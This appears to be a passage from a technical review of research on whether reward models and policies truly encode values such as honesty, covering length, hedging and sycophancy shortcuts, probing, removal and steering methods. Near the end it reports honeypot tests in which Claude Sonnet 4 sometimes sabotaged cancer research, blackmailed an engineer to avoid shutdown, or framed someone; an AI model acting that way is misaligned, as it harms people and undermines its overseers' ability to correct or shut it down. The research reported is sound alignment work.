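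The honesty example also has counterexamples: in 100 of the 1,000 training pairs, the honest answer is the shorter one. Whether 10% is enough would depend on the ratio of the two codelengths in the base model, which the developer could measure before training. A preference pair can also provide more evidence than a single sentence. If the shorter answer is honest and wins, the pair shows both that length without honesty loses and that honesty without length wins. The training data in Lovering and colleagues' experiments contained only the first kind of evidence.

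### The same bias in reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested whether the pattern also holds for policies. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to continue the openings of film reviews. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. A separate sentiment model scored the text. Positive text earned a high reward if the prompt had the target feature, and otherwise negative text did.

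These are four of their six sentiment tasks, with codelengths in bits. The last column gives the share of counterexamples that GPT-2 needed before it earned high rewards on prompts with only the spurious feature:

| Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL(s) | MDL(t) | Ratio | Share needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even number of spaces near the start | Opening dash | 171 | 907 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
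| High rating out of 10 | The word "review" after the rating | 117 | 207 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Opening "A" | 113 | 174 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Opening dash | Even number of spaces near the start | 897 | 159 | 5.64 | none |

The required share rises as the target gets harder to extract, but the middle rows are weak evidence for this. Each of their ratios has a standard deviation of 0.05 across probe runs, so their order could easily be reversed.

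The 0.5 in the top row is also weak evidence that GPT-2 learned the target. At that share, three-quarters of the training prompts call for negative text, and a policy that always writes negative text earns high rewards on every counterexample. Rewards on prompts with both features fell sharply in this task, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 had learned to ignore the prompt and always write negative text.

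Training without counterexamples gives better support. Across the tasks, when the target feature was easier to extract relative to the shortcut, policies got higher reward on prompts where the two features disagreed. Once Cruz and colleagues added counterexamples, results were mixed on prompts that had only the target feature, a type of prompt that never appeared in training. Even when GPT-2 learned that the shortcut was irrelevant, it did not always learn which feature was relevant.

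The experiment considered one shortcut at a time, used artificial features of the prompt, and left out runs in which the policy did badly on prompts with neither feature. Results for a larger GPT-2 were similar but relied on codelengths from the smaller one. It is unclear how far these findings apply to current policies, which are vastly larger and can rely on any of many overlapping features. *MultiContrievers* (2024) later used extractability to study shortcuts and gender bias in models that retrieve documents. But *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) points out that extending the measure to models that learn from examples in their prompt, a common way to use large models, is not straightforward.

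### Length, hedging and agreement in current reward models

Length is an easy shortcut for reward models to learn because longer answers are often better. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* notes that people usually prefer more detailed and comprehensive answers, which use more words. Developers of recent reward models have curated their data to weaken this correlation.

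In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how well this worked on four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa. For grade-school maths problems, they collected wrong answers, correct answers of similar length (about 180 words) and padded versions of the correct answers (477 words on average). A reward model without a length bias should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

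The DeBERTa model was at chance with answers of normal length but usually chose the correct answer when that answer was padded, so it was responding to length. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a wrong answer to a padded correct one, apparently because the curation had overcorrected. Yet one of these models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, tended to give longer answers higher scores on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.27. A reward model can thus favour length on one kind of question and penalize it on another, and a test whose honest answers are all short could miss the penalty.

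Hedging matters even more for the honesty example, because honest answers often admit a limit. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. A rule that favours confident wording is about as simple as one that favours length, and it works against honesty.

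For sycophancy, they kept only the questions that each reward model answered correctly without help, then had the user suggest an answer. The table shows how often the reward model went along with the suggestion, in percent:

| Reward model | Wrong suggestion | Correct suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
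| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |

The DeBERTa model agreed about equally often whether the user was right or wrong. The AllenAI model clearly distinguished the two cases but still abandoned a correct judgment more than half the time. Agreement can pass as good advice much more easily when a user describes a quarrel than on questions like these, which have checkable answers.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether particular writing styles received higher rewards. For each of ten language models, they measured how much more probable a response was under that model than under the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. The average strength of the correlation was only about 0.1, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16% of the variation in reward ranks.

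They then tried to remove the biases. For hedging, they subtracted the average vector of direct answers from that of hedged answers and removed the resulting direction from the reward model's representations. This reduced the bias, and the same approach worked for length and position biases. Removing all three lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. For sycophancy, the intervention could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other harm. They class sycophancy and style as complex biases that a single linear direction approximates poorly.

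Shortcuts are not always simpler than the value. To favour agreement, a model must infer what the user believes and compare it with the response, which may be no easier than checking a plain fact. A search for suspiciously simple rules would therefore find a preference for length or hedging more readily than sycophancy.

### Rewards that ignore the prompt

A reward model can also lower its training loss by scoring responses without using the prompt. Each training pair usually has its own two responses, so training doesn't require the model to learn that the better answer to one prompt would be the worse answer to another. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) took pairs from the training data of QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, and replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset. The score gaps between the responses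 stayed centred on their original values.

They split the gap for a pair of responses into a prompt-free part, which is the same for every prompt, and a prompt-related part:

gap(x) = prompt-related gap(x) + prompt-free gap

The prompt-free gap is the number that makes the prompt-related part neutral on average:

average over prompts x of sigmoid(gap(x) − prompt-free gap) = 1/2

This average gives more weight to prompts that are likely to produce the two responses. Suppose a pair has a gap of 3 with its own prompt and 1 with another, equally weighted prompt. The prompt-free gap is then 2, since sigmoid(1) and sigmoid(−1) average 1/2. Only 1 of the 3 points depends on the prompt.

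To see how a shortcut affects the two parts, Mao and colleagues built a training set in which the preferred response was the longer one in 80% of pairs. They used it to train a reward model from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The prompt-free gap quickly grew in favour of longer responses, despite the 20% of counterexamples. The model's average score on RewardBench was 50.6%, close to chance. When training prioritised pairs with small prompt-free gaps, the score rose to 55.8%.

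Another training set included reversed copies of some pairs, with an added instruction, such as "Give a response that is as short as possible", that made the reversal reasonable. A model that used the instruction could learn from both versions. With ordinary training, however, adding the reversed copies lowered the score from 52.0% to 46.4%. Prioritizing pairs with small prompt-free gaps raised it back to 51.6%. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 300,000 ordinary pairs, the same method raised accuracy from 72% to 82%.

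A large prompt-free gap is a useful warning, but it does not by itself identify a shortcut. Clear writing improves the answer to almost any question, so a reward for it would count as prompt-free even though it is legitimate. Sycophancy depends on what the user said, so it belongs to the prompt-related part that the method tries to strengthen. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that rewards may not divide neatly into a sum of two parts, so they do not use the prompt-related part as a score.

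### Implicit rewards and surface wording

The form of the preference model affects which shortcuts it learns. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares explicit reward models, which have a linear head, with the implicit ones that DPO trains. Both kinds started from the same language models and were trained on the same preference pairs with the same loss.

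In a controlled experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred responses were four ways of agreeing, and the rejected ones four ways of disagreeing. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these responses perfectly on training and test prompts. On paraphrases of the same responses, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, while the implicit ones scored about 2%. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models consistently ranked the paraphrases in the wrong order.

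The mathematics of a single training step explains how this can happen. With the representations held fixed, a step on one pair changes an explicit model's score for a new response in proportion to

h(new) · (h(preferred) − h(rejected))

When a reward model scores responses from their vectors, training that raises the preferred response's score probably raises a paraphrase's score too, because their vectors are similar. An implicit reward depends on the probability of each word. The probabilities of all possible next words add up to one, so making one wording more likely can make others less likely, including paraphrases. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-word responses and fixed representations, an implicit reward model ranks responses with unseen words no better than chance.

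With ordinary preference data and six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the results were less one-sided. These are average accuracies in percent:

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General chat | Similar pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Maths | Similar pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
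| Maths | Maths in a different form | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Explicit models did better on new wording, but after training on chat, implicit models did ten points better on maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. In the honesty example, moving from medicine to relationship advice changes both the wording and the subject, so it is unclear from these results which kind of model would do better. The results do show that a developer who has found a general honesty feature in a reward model can't assume that a DPO policy trained on the same pairs uses it.

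### Probes take shortcuts too

A probe can learn a shortcut even if the model it examines does not, and the proposed test has to allow for this. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied probes that use a language model's last-layer activations to detect harmful requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but naive Bayes classifiers that used only counts of words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% on the same task.

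The probes did far worse on new datasets. Those trained on one set of harmful prompts recognized between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two other sets. A plausible reason is that the harmful training prompts were mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly instructions, whereas the new harmful prompts were instructions too.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same structure, turning a request about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, they labelled 83% to 100% correctly. The probes also mislabelled 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process.

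The results on the cleaned prompts show that the probes relied heavily on phrasing. They don't rule out that the language models represent harm, because a probe could succeed on the training data without using such a representation. Adding the cleaned prompts to the training data, with correct labels, would have forced the probes to rely on something other than phrasing. The recovery after rephrasing is also hard to interpret, since a probe that classified every rephrased prompt as harmless would score just as well.

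A control task with random labels would not have exposed this problem, for the reasons given earlier, and measuring codelength might have made it worse. If phrasing is easier to decode than harm, a probe that relies on phrasing has the shorter code. The surface-only classifier that Braun requires is a better safeguard. In the honesty example, if word counts alone predict which medical answer is honest, a short code from the reward model's vectors is weak evidence that they encode anything beyond word counts.

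### When the value needs the longer description

The opposite worry is that an accurate description of human values may take many bits. AI alignment researchers have often argued that no short formula captures what people care about. Honesty, for example, has to allow for novels, surprise parties, and patients who have asked not to hear their prognosis. A reward model that handles such cases well would have a longer description than one that always prefers the literally true answer, so choosing the model with the shortest description would mean choosing the cruder value.

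Pretraining may remove some of this difficulty. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has already learned structure that a useful rule would otherwise have to describe, so it can learn complex rules from smaller datasets. Consistent with this, Lovering and colleagues found that some grammatical rules were easier to extract from pretrained models than surface features were. Experiments would be needed to show whether the same is true of honesty, which has many exceptions.

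The value may also be of intermediate complexity. In the theory behind Marty and colleagues' digit experiments, networks may learn a robust rule only at intermediate dataset sizes, after a simple shortcut and before a complicated rule that exploits peculiarities of the training data. In the experiments, networks relied on the digit's shape most at intermediate dataset sizes, then less as they learned the many watermark patterns. The equivalent for preferences would be a reward model that first favours length, then favours honesty, and then recognizes individual writers. Beyond some point, more data and longer codes would no longer be good signs.

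A more direct way to change the composition of the data is to include more conflict pairs. With enough of them, even a complicated value has a shorter total code than the shortcut. In the earlier example with some mislabelled pairs, the length rule leaves 469 bits to encode per 1,000 labels and a perfect honesty rule leaves 194, so honesty gives the shorter total only if its description is at most 275 bits longer than that of the length rule. If half of the pairs are conflict pairs instead, length predicts nothing and leaves the full 1,000 bits. Honesty can then take up to 806 more bits to describe and still give the shorter total.

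Comparing codelengths between finished reward models is likewise informative when the models are equally accurate on unseen pairs where the shortcut and the value disagree. Suppose two models each rank 95% of such pairs correctly, but encoding the honesty labels takes 300 bits with the first model's vectors and 600 with the second's. The second model may be relying on a separate rule for each subject. If the first model ranks only 80% of the pairs correctly, we can conclude little from the comparison, because the second model's extra bits may be necessary to handle hard cases.

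Using test pairs to distinguish a value from its shortcuts requires knowing which shortcuts to test. Pairs that set honesty against length, for example, don't control for hedging, agreement or style. A reward model that penalizes padding and rewards confident wording could do well when the honest answer is short, but fail when it is long and begins by admitting doubt.

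## Information a model holds but does not use

A reward model may not use honesty when it scores responses, even if a probe can accurately predict honesty from the model's vectors in every domain and conflict pairs have ruled out length, hedging and agreement as explanations for the probe's accuracy. That accuracy shows that honesty can be computed from the vectors, but not that the reward head computes it.

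### How a score can ignore a readable feature

If a vector has two entries, one for length and one for honesty, and the reward head has weights w = (1, 0), then the score is the length, even though a probe with weights (0, 1) recovers honesty perfectly. In a real reward model with 4,096 entries per vector, the score depends on only one direction, so the vector can vary in the 4,095 directions orthogonal to it without changing the score.

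To find out whether honesty affects the score, a researcher needs to know how the vector changes when a response becomes honest and nothing else about it changes. If that change is δ and the head's weights are w, the score changes by w · δ. Comparing w with the probe's weights can be misleading because those weights can differ a lot from δ. Suppose the vector's first entry is length and its second is length plus honesty. Then δ = (0, 1), but the probe has to subtract the first entry from the second to isolate honesty, so its weights are (−1, 1). If w = (1, 0), then w · δ is 0 and honesty has no effect on the score. Yet the cosine between w and the probe's weights is −0.71, which would suggest that the head strongly penalizes honesty.

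Subtracting the average vector of dishonest responses from the average vector of honest ones usually gives a better estimate of δ, but the result also includes any other average difference between the two groups. If the honest responses are one unit longer on average, the difference in this example is (1, 2), and its dot product with the head is 1, all of it due to length. Response lengths therefore need to be balanced between the groups here too.

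### Properties that the task never needed

Training does little to make a model discard information it doesn't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in an early controlled experiment in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Other versions contained only singular subjects or only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equal number of ordinary examples.

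They then probed the networks for the property, using sentences in which it varied. These are the probes' accuracies for one type of network, in percent, where guessing would score 50:

| Property | Pretrained word vectors: ordinary training | Pretrained word vectors: property constant | Random word vectors: ordinary training | Random word vectors: property constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
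| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant in training made almost no difference. The probes could not have reached these accuracies by memorizing words, because the relevant words in their test sentences did not appear in their training sentences. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. Networks that started with random word vectors encoded less, but their probes were still more accurate than guessing.

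Ravichander and colleagues ran a simpler experiment with pairs of strings made of the letters a and b. The second string "followed" from the first if both began with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller vectors retained less of this information. Reward models have very large vectors, so they have plenty of room for properties that don't affect the score.

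These results show that a probe's output would be the same whether or not the ordinary networks used tense, so the networks may have used it.

### Removing a property and watching the output

If a model uses a property, removing the property from its vectors should change what the model does. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the direction that it used. For a direction v of length 1, the new vector is

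h′ = h − (v · h) v

They then trained another probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the altered vectors to the rest of the model.

They tried this on BERT's final layer, measuring how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. With intact vectors, BERT was about 94% accurate. The other results, also in percent, were:

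| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

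Probes could read phrase boundaries from BERT quite well, but removing that information did not harm BERT's word predictions. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six are too few to establish much. The phrase boundary result also came from a test in which the input included the word BERT had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries when it predicts a missing word.

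The large effects are harder to interpret. To remove grammatical relations, the method took out 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, and almost any model would fail after losing that much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the tests and found that random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of them. They also tried two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, based on the class averages, and LEACE provably removes all linearly readable information about the property.

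With these methods, removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 15 and 7 points, compared with 85 points for the original method. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than half a point. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the correct labels back to the vectors and retrained the output layer, accuracy recovered to about 97%. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but much less than the original method suggested.

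### When removal damages something else

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe for one property often relies partly on correlated properties, so removing the probe's direction damages those too. They prove this can happen even when the vectors contain a clean feature that predicts the property perfectly. A standard linear classifier maximizes the gap between two classes, so it will use a correlated feature if that widens the gap for the hardest examples.

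In the two-entry example, let the first entry be honesty and the second length, and let the head score only length. If honest answers tend to be longer, the probe for honesty might settle on the slanted direction (0.8, 0.6). Removing that direction changes the score from

length

to

0.64 × length − 0.48 × honesty

The original reward model ignored honesty but the altered one penalizes it, so a researcher who saw the scores change might wrongly conclude that the original had used honesty. Kumar and colleagues give a similar example of a profession classifier that starts using gender only after someone tries to remove gender from its vectors. In their experiments, as the correlation grew, Elazar and colleagues' method removed more of the features needed for the main task, until the classifier did no better than chance.

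Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, argue that this objection applies mainly to removal. A researcher can instead change a property to its opposite, for example by editing BERT's vectors so that they represent a singular subject as plural. The paper compares both approaches on sentences in which BERT had to choose between verb forms such as "lock" and "locks". It uses separate probes to measure whether each edit fully changed the intended property and left another noun's grammatical number unchanged.

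At every layer, changing the property worked better than removing it, but no method was reliable at all layers. Linear edits were more reliable in later layers and nonlinear edits in earlier layers. The separate probes could have shared the faults of the probes used for editing. To reduce this risk, Canby and colleagues trained the separate probes on different sentences, in which the grammatical numbers of the two nouns were unrelated.

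### The reward head as a yardstick

Researchers who study BERT have to run an altered vector through the model to see what happens. For the final vector of a reward model, they can calculate the result:

w · h′ = w · h − (w · v)(v · h)

If the direction v is at right angles to the head w, then w · v is 0 and removing v does not change the scores. Removing a single direction v completely from the vector gives the same scores as replacing w with w − (w · v) v. Fein and colleagues removed bias directions from the vector, while *BiasReducer* (2026) adjusts the head. *BiasReducer* sets the size of each adjustment to balance larger changes in the scores against lost accuracy on held-out pairs.

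*reward-lens* compares directions with the head for six concepts in two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM. It finds each direction from contrasting responses, such as formal and informal ones. It then adds different amounts of the direction to the model's activations, an intervention known as steering, and measures the change in score per unit added:

| Concept | Skywork: cosine with head | Skywork: change in score | ArmoRM: cosine with head | ArmoRM: change in score |
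| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | 0.340 | +1.002 | 0.074 | +0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | +0.911 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | +0.847 | 0.080 | +0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | +0.825 | 0.047 | +0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | +0.766 | 0.062 | +0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | +0.711 | 0.080 | +0.0063 |

Random directions in a space this large would rarely have a cosine beyond 0.05, so the Skywork figures are not due to chance. But they are suspiciously similar. The confidence and hedging directions raise the score by similar amounts, even though the two concepts are near opposites. Perhaps all six directions share a component that has little to do with the concepts, such as one reflecting how polished the contrasting responses were.

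Steering adds little independent evidence for Skywork. Dividing each change in score by the cosine gives between 2.8 and 2.95 for all six concepts, as expected if steering took place close to the head and measured w · v again. ArmoRM's changes are much smaller, partly because its scores are on a smaller scale, with two responses typically differing by less than 0.1.

In tests on actual responses, Skywork gave lower scores to longer and more confident versions, even though its verbosity and confidence directions both raise the score. Each test used only two or three pairs, so the results don't prove the directions wrong, but they show why a developer should check that a direction predicts how scores change when someone edits the text.

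Comparing a direction with the head also works only near the end of the network. In Skywork, the score gap between two responses reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers. A direction from a middle layer could look unrelated to the head and still affect the score after later layers transform it.

### Contribution and causal effect

The final vector is a sum of outputs from all the earlier components, so the score is a sum as well:

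score = w · (initial vector) + sum of w · (output of each component) + constant

Each term is a component's attribution. Activation patching instead measures how much the score changes when the researcher replaces a component's activations for one response with its activations for the other and reruns the model.

*reward-lens* compared the two measures across 64 components, namely the attention block and the MLP block in each of 32 layers. Attention blocks move information between tokens, and MLP blocks process each token separately. If attribution predicted causal effects, the rank correlation between the two would be strongly positive. It was not:

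| Pair tested for | Skywork | ArmoRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Each figure comes from one preference pair, because patching all 64 components takes about half an hour. One pair is enough to show that the measures can disagree, but not to estimate how much they usually disagree.

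For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last MLP block had the largest attribution, at 5.6 points, but patching the last few blocks had almost no effect. *reward-lens* suggests that parallel paths compensate for the lost component. That explanation doesn't fit the last block, which is followed only by a normalization step and the head. The last block may instead add roughly the same amount to both responses' scores, in which case swapping its activations would change little.

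Patching can also give misleading results. Replacing the output of the first MLP block changed the score by 30 points, though the two responses in a helpfulness pair typically differ by about 6. Changing the earliest layers for the whole text may simply have disrupted the network's computation. *reward-lens* includes a tool that flags patched activations far outside their normal range, and any such test of honesty should use a similar check.

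### Ten values in six chat models

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) used probing and steering to test whether a model links an abstract idea of a value to concrete situations. They studied ten values in six open chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The values were patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest.

For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones. The researchers collected short explanations of all 800 sentences, and GPT-4o scored every word of these from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value. A linear probe learned to predict the scores from a model's activations. The researchers then applied each probe, without retraining, to three kinds of text:

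- new abstract explanations of a value
- stories about concrete events, such as children deciphering a diary they found in an attic
- written reasoning about a decision

In all six models and for all three kinds of text, probes gave higher scores to texts about their own value than to texts about other values. Three newer language models also rated the stories, and their ratings agreed well with the probes. This is good evidence that the six models' activations for a definition of curiosity have something in common with their activations for a story about it.

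Steering gave different results. The researchers added a value's direction to the activations while the model read a text, then asked it either whether the text was relevant to the value or which of two actions to choose. Adding more of the direction made the model more likely to call a story relevant and to choose the matching action, but did not change its judgments about abstract explanations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors, and conclude that the models show "genuine value understanding".

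The contrast between abstract and concrete texts may come from how the texts were selected. The stories and decisions included only cases in which the model was reasonably undecided before steering, whereas the model was nearly always certain about the abstract explanations. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds of answering "relevant", an undecided model moves from 50% to 88%. A model that starts at 99% on half of the texts and 1% on the rest moves only from 50% to 53% on average. Zhang and colleagues note that such certain cases are hard to steer. Comparing changes in log-odds, or testing abstract texts on which the model is undecided, would show whether there is any real difference.

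The training labels are another weakness. They reflect GPT-4o's judgments of relevance, and the prompt required every relevant sentence to contain the name of the value. The unrelated sentences described things like a breeze in a park. A probe could therefore learn to detect vocabulary associated with each value. Success on stories that never name the value shows that the probe isn't just detecting the name, but a story about curiosity will still tend to contain words like "discover" and "hidden". The main experiments include no baseline that uses only word counts.

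Even with perfect labels, the probes would measure whether a text is about a value, not whether the model favours that value. A speech for patriotism and a satire against it are both highly relevant to patriotism. The reward model that Puri and Prakash trained to prefer harmful medical advice still had to distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones. A harm probe could therefore work equally well on that model before and after training, even though harm lowered the score before training and raised it afterwards.

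Steering comes closer to testing this, because it changes decisions. But it shows what happens when someone forces an activation beyond its usual level, which is not necessarily how the model decides when left alone. It may also affect more than the intended value. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, tested an existing steering method on Llama-3-8B and found that steering towards achievement also strengthened power, stimulation and other values. They call this value leakage and measure it as

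leakage ratio = rise in value B when steering towards A / rise in value B when steering towards B

If steering towards achievement raises power by 10 points, and steering towards power raises it by 40, the leakage ratio is 0.25. The measure counts decreases as zero, so random variation would produce some apparent leakage. The paper's method edits a small number of neurons and leaks less. It selects those neurons with probes that were more than 95% accurate, but some leakage remained, mostly between related values. High probe accuracy therefore does not guarantee a direction that changes only one value.

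### Convincing results from random networks

Several methods for explaining neural networks, including probes and some causal methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this problem is similar to one shown in a 2009 neuroscience study. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Without a correction for the number of comparisons, a standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

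The paper proposes a hypothesis test. The researcher runs the entire analysis on the trained network and on B copies of it with random weights, and then computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, of which four match or beat the trained one, p is 5/101, or just under 0.05.

In one experiment, linear probes used BERT's activations to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of randomly initialized networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks. Random layers mix up the information in a text without destroying it, so a probe can often still find the words that indicate the label.

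Another experiment used Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The vectors for the names' tokens explained about 45% of the variation before any layer processed them. After layers with random weights, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the initial vectors and, by the end, clearly better than the random layers. Training had added some geographical structure, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

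A reward model can easily outperform a random network, so its pretrained base is a more informative comparison. The paper also lists less drastic baselines, such as randomizing one block or randomly rotating the vectors. Random rotation would destroy any real alignment with the reward head, which makes it useful for testing that alignment, but not for testing a linear probe's accuracy, since the probe can rotate its weights to match.

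A probe can do better on a trained model than on a random network even if the model doesn't use the property. Removal tests can also miss a property that the model does use, because the output may not change. In the paper's example, a network copies an input X, either 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Deleting either copy alone changes nothing because the other is enough. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 does change the output, which shows that the network uses A. A reward model could likewise store honesty in two places in its middle layers, which is another reason to swap in the opposite value as well as deleting the property.

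### Checks for a claim about use

Before concluding that a reward model uses a value, a researcher should be able to rule out several other explanations for the probe's results:

| Check | Explanation it helps rule out |
| --- | --- |
| Compare the probe with word counts, a control task, random networks and the pretrained base | The text, the probe or earlier training supplied the result |
| Estimate the value's direction from pairs with balanced length, tone and confidence | The direction mixes the value with a shortcut |
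| Compare its dot product with the head against those of unrelated properties | Most directions estimated this way would raise the score |
| Swap the value's component between two responses and measure the change in score | The vectors contain the value, but the score ignores it |
| Use separate probes to check what the swap changed | The swap also changed length, tone or another value |
| Edit the text itself, including in unfamiliar domains | The effect exists only for artificial activations |

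In the honesty example, suppose the honest response scores an average of 2.0 points higher than the dishonest one in new relationship pairs. The researcher takes the honest response's final vector and replaces its component along the honesty direction with the dishonest response's component. If the lead falls to 0.5, three-quarters of it depended on that direction. If it falls only to 1.9, the reward model hardly uses the information the probe detects there, and some other feature produces most of the preference. Swapping the components along directions for unrelated properties, such as whether the response mentions a month, should change the lead very little.

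The swap at the final vector is only arithmetic, so its value as evidence depends on how well the direction isolates honesty. Editing the text tests this more directly. The evidence that the direction isolates honesty is much stronger if removing a false claim from a response raises its score by about as much as the direction predicts, and padding the response does not.

A policy has no reward head to compare with, so the researcher has to intervene on its activations and observe what it writes.

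## Rules and values in fine-tuned policies

A reward model scores each response, but a policy does not, so researchers have to infer what a policy favours from the text it generates or the probabilities it assigns to different answers. Both can change with the wording of the prompt.

### Stated values and chosen actions

In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) measured how stable a policy's stated values are. They gave 206 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, to open language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They call this "probing", although it involves no classifier. They read each answer from the probability of the option's letter, the probability of the whole option, or ten sampled replies.

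The researchers then changed details that should not matter, such as the prompt format, the order of the option labels, or whether the labels were letters or numbers. The answers shifted a lot under all three ways of reading them, though larger models were more stable. For some models, looking up the letter "A" with a space in front of it instead of without one could change more than half of the answers.

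The models' stated values also predicted their choices poorly. For each survey question, GPT-4 wrote everyday scenarios with two possible actions, such as taking in elderly parents or finding them a care home. In most cases, the correlation between a model's survey answers and its ratings of the matching actions was only 0.1 to 0.3. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may be more consistent.

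In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario that gives an AI agent a chance to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They suggest that where safety training does not cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about AIs in stories. If so, some of its good conduct depends on the Claude character, and a test that always uses that name would not detect this dependence.

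### Training on the test and training on advice

The sabotage scenario is one of three honeypots, which are fictional situations that offer an AI agent an unethical way to reach its goal. In the other two, the agent can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, or frame someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues compared how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, on average across the three honeypots, after several kinds of extra training. The model could not have memorized the scenarios, because it was pretrained before Anthropic published them.

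| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, in which the assistant declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, in which it also reasons about ethics | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

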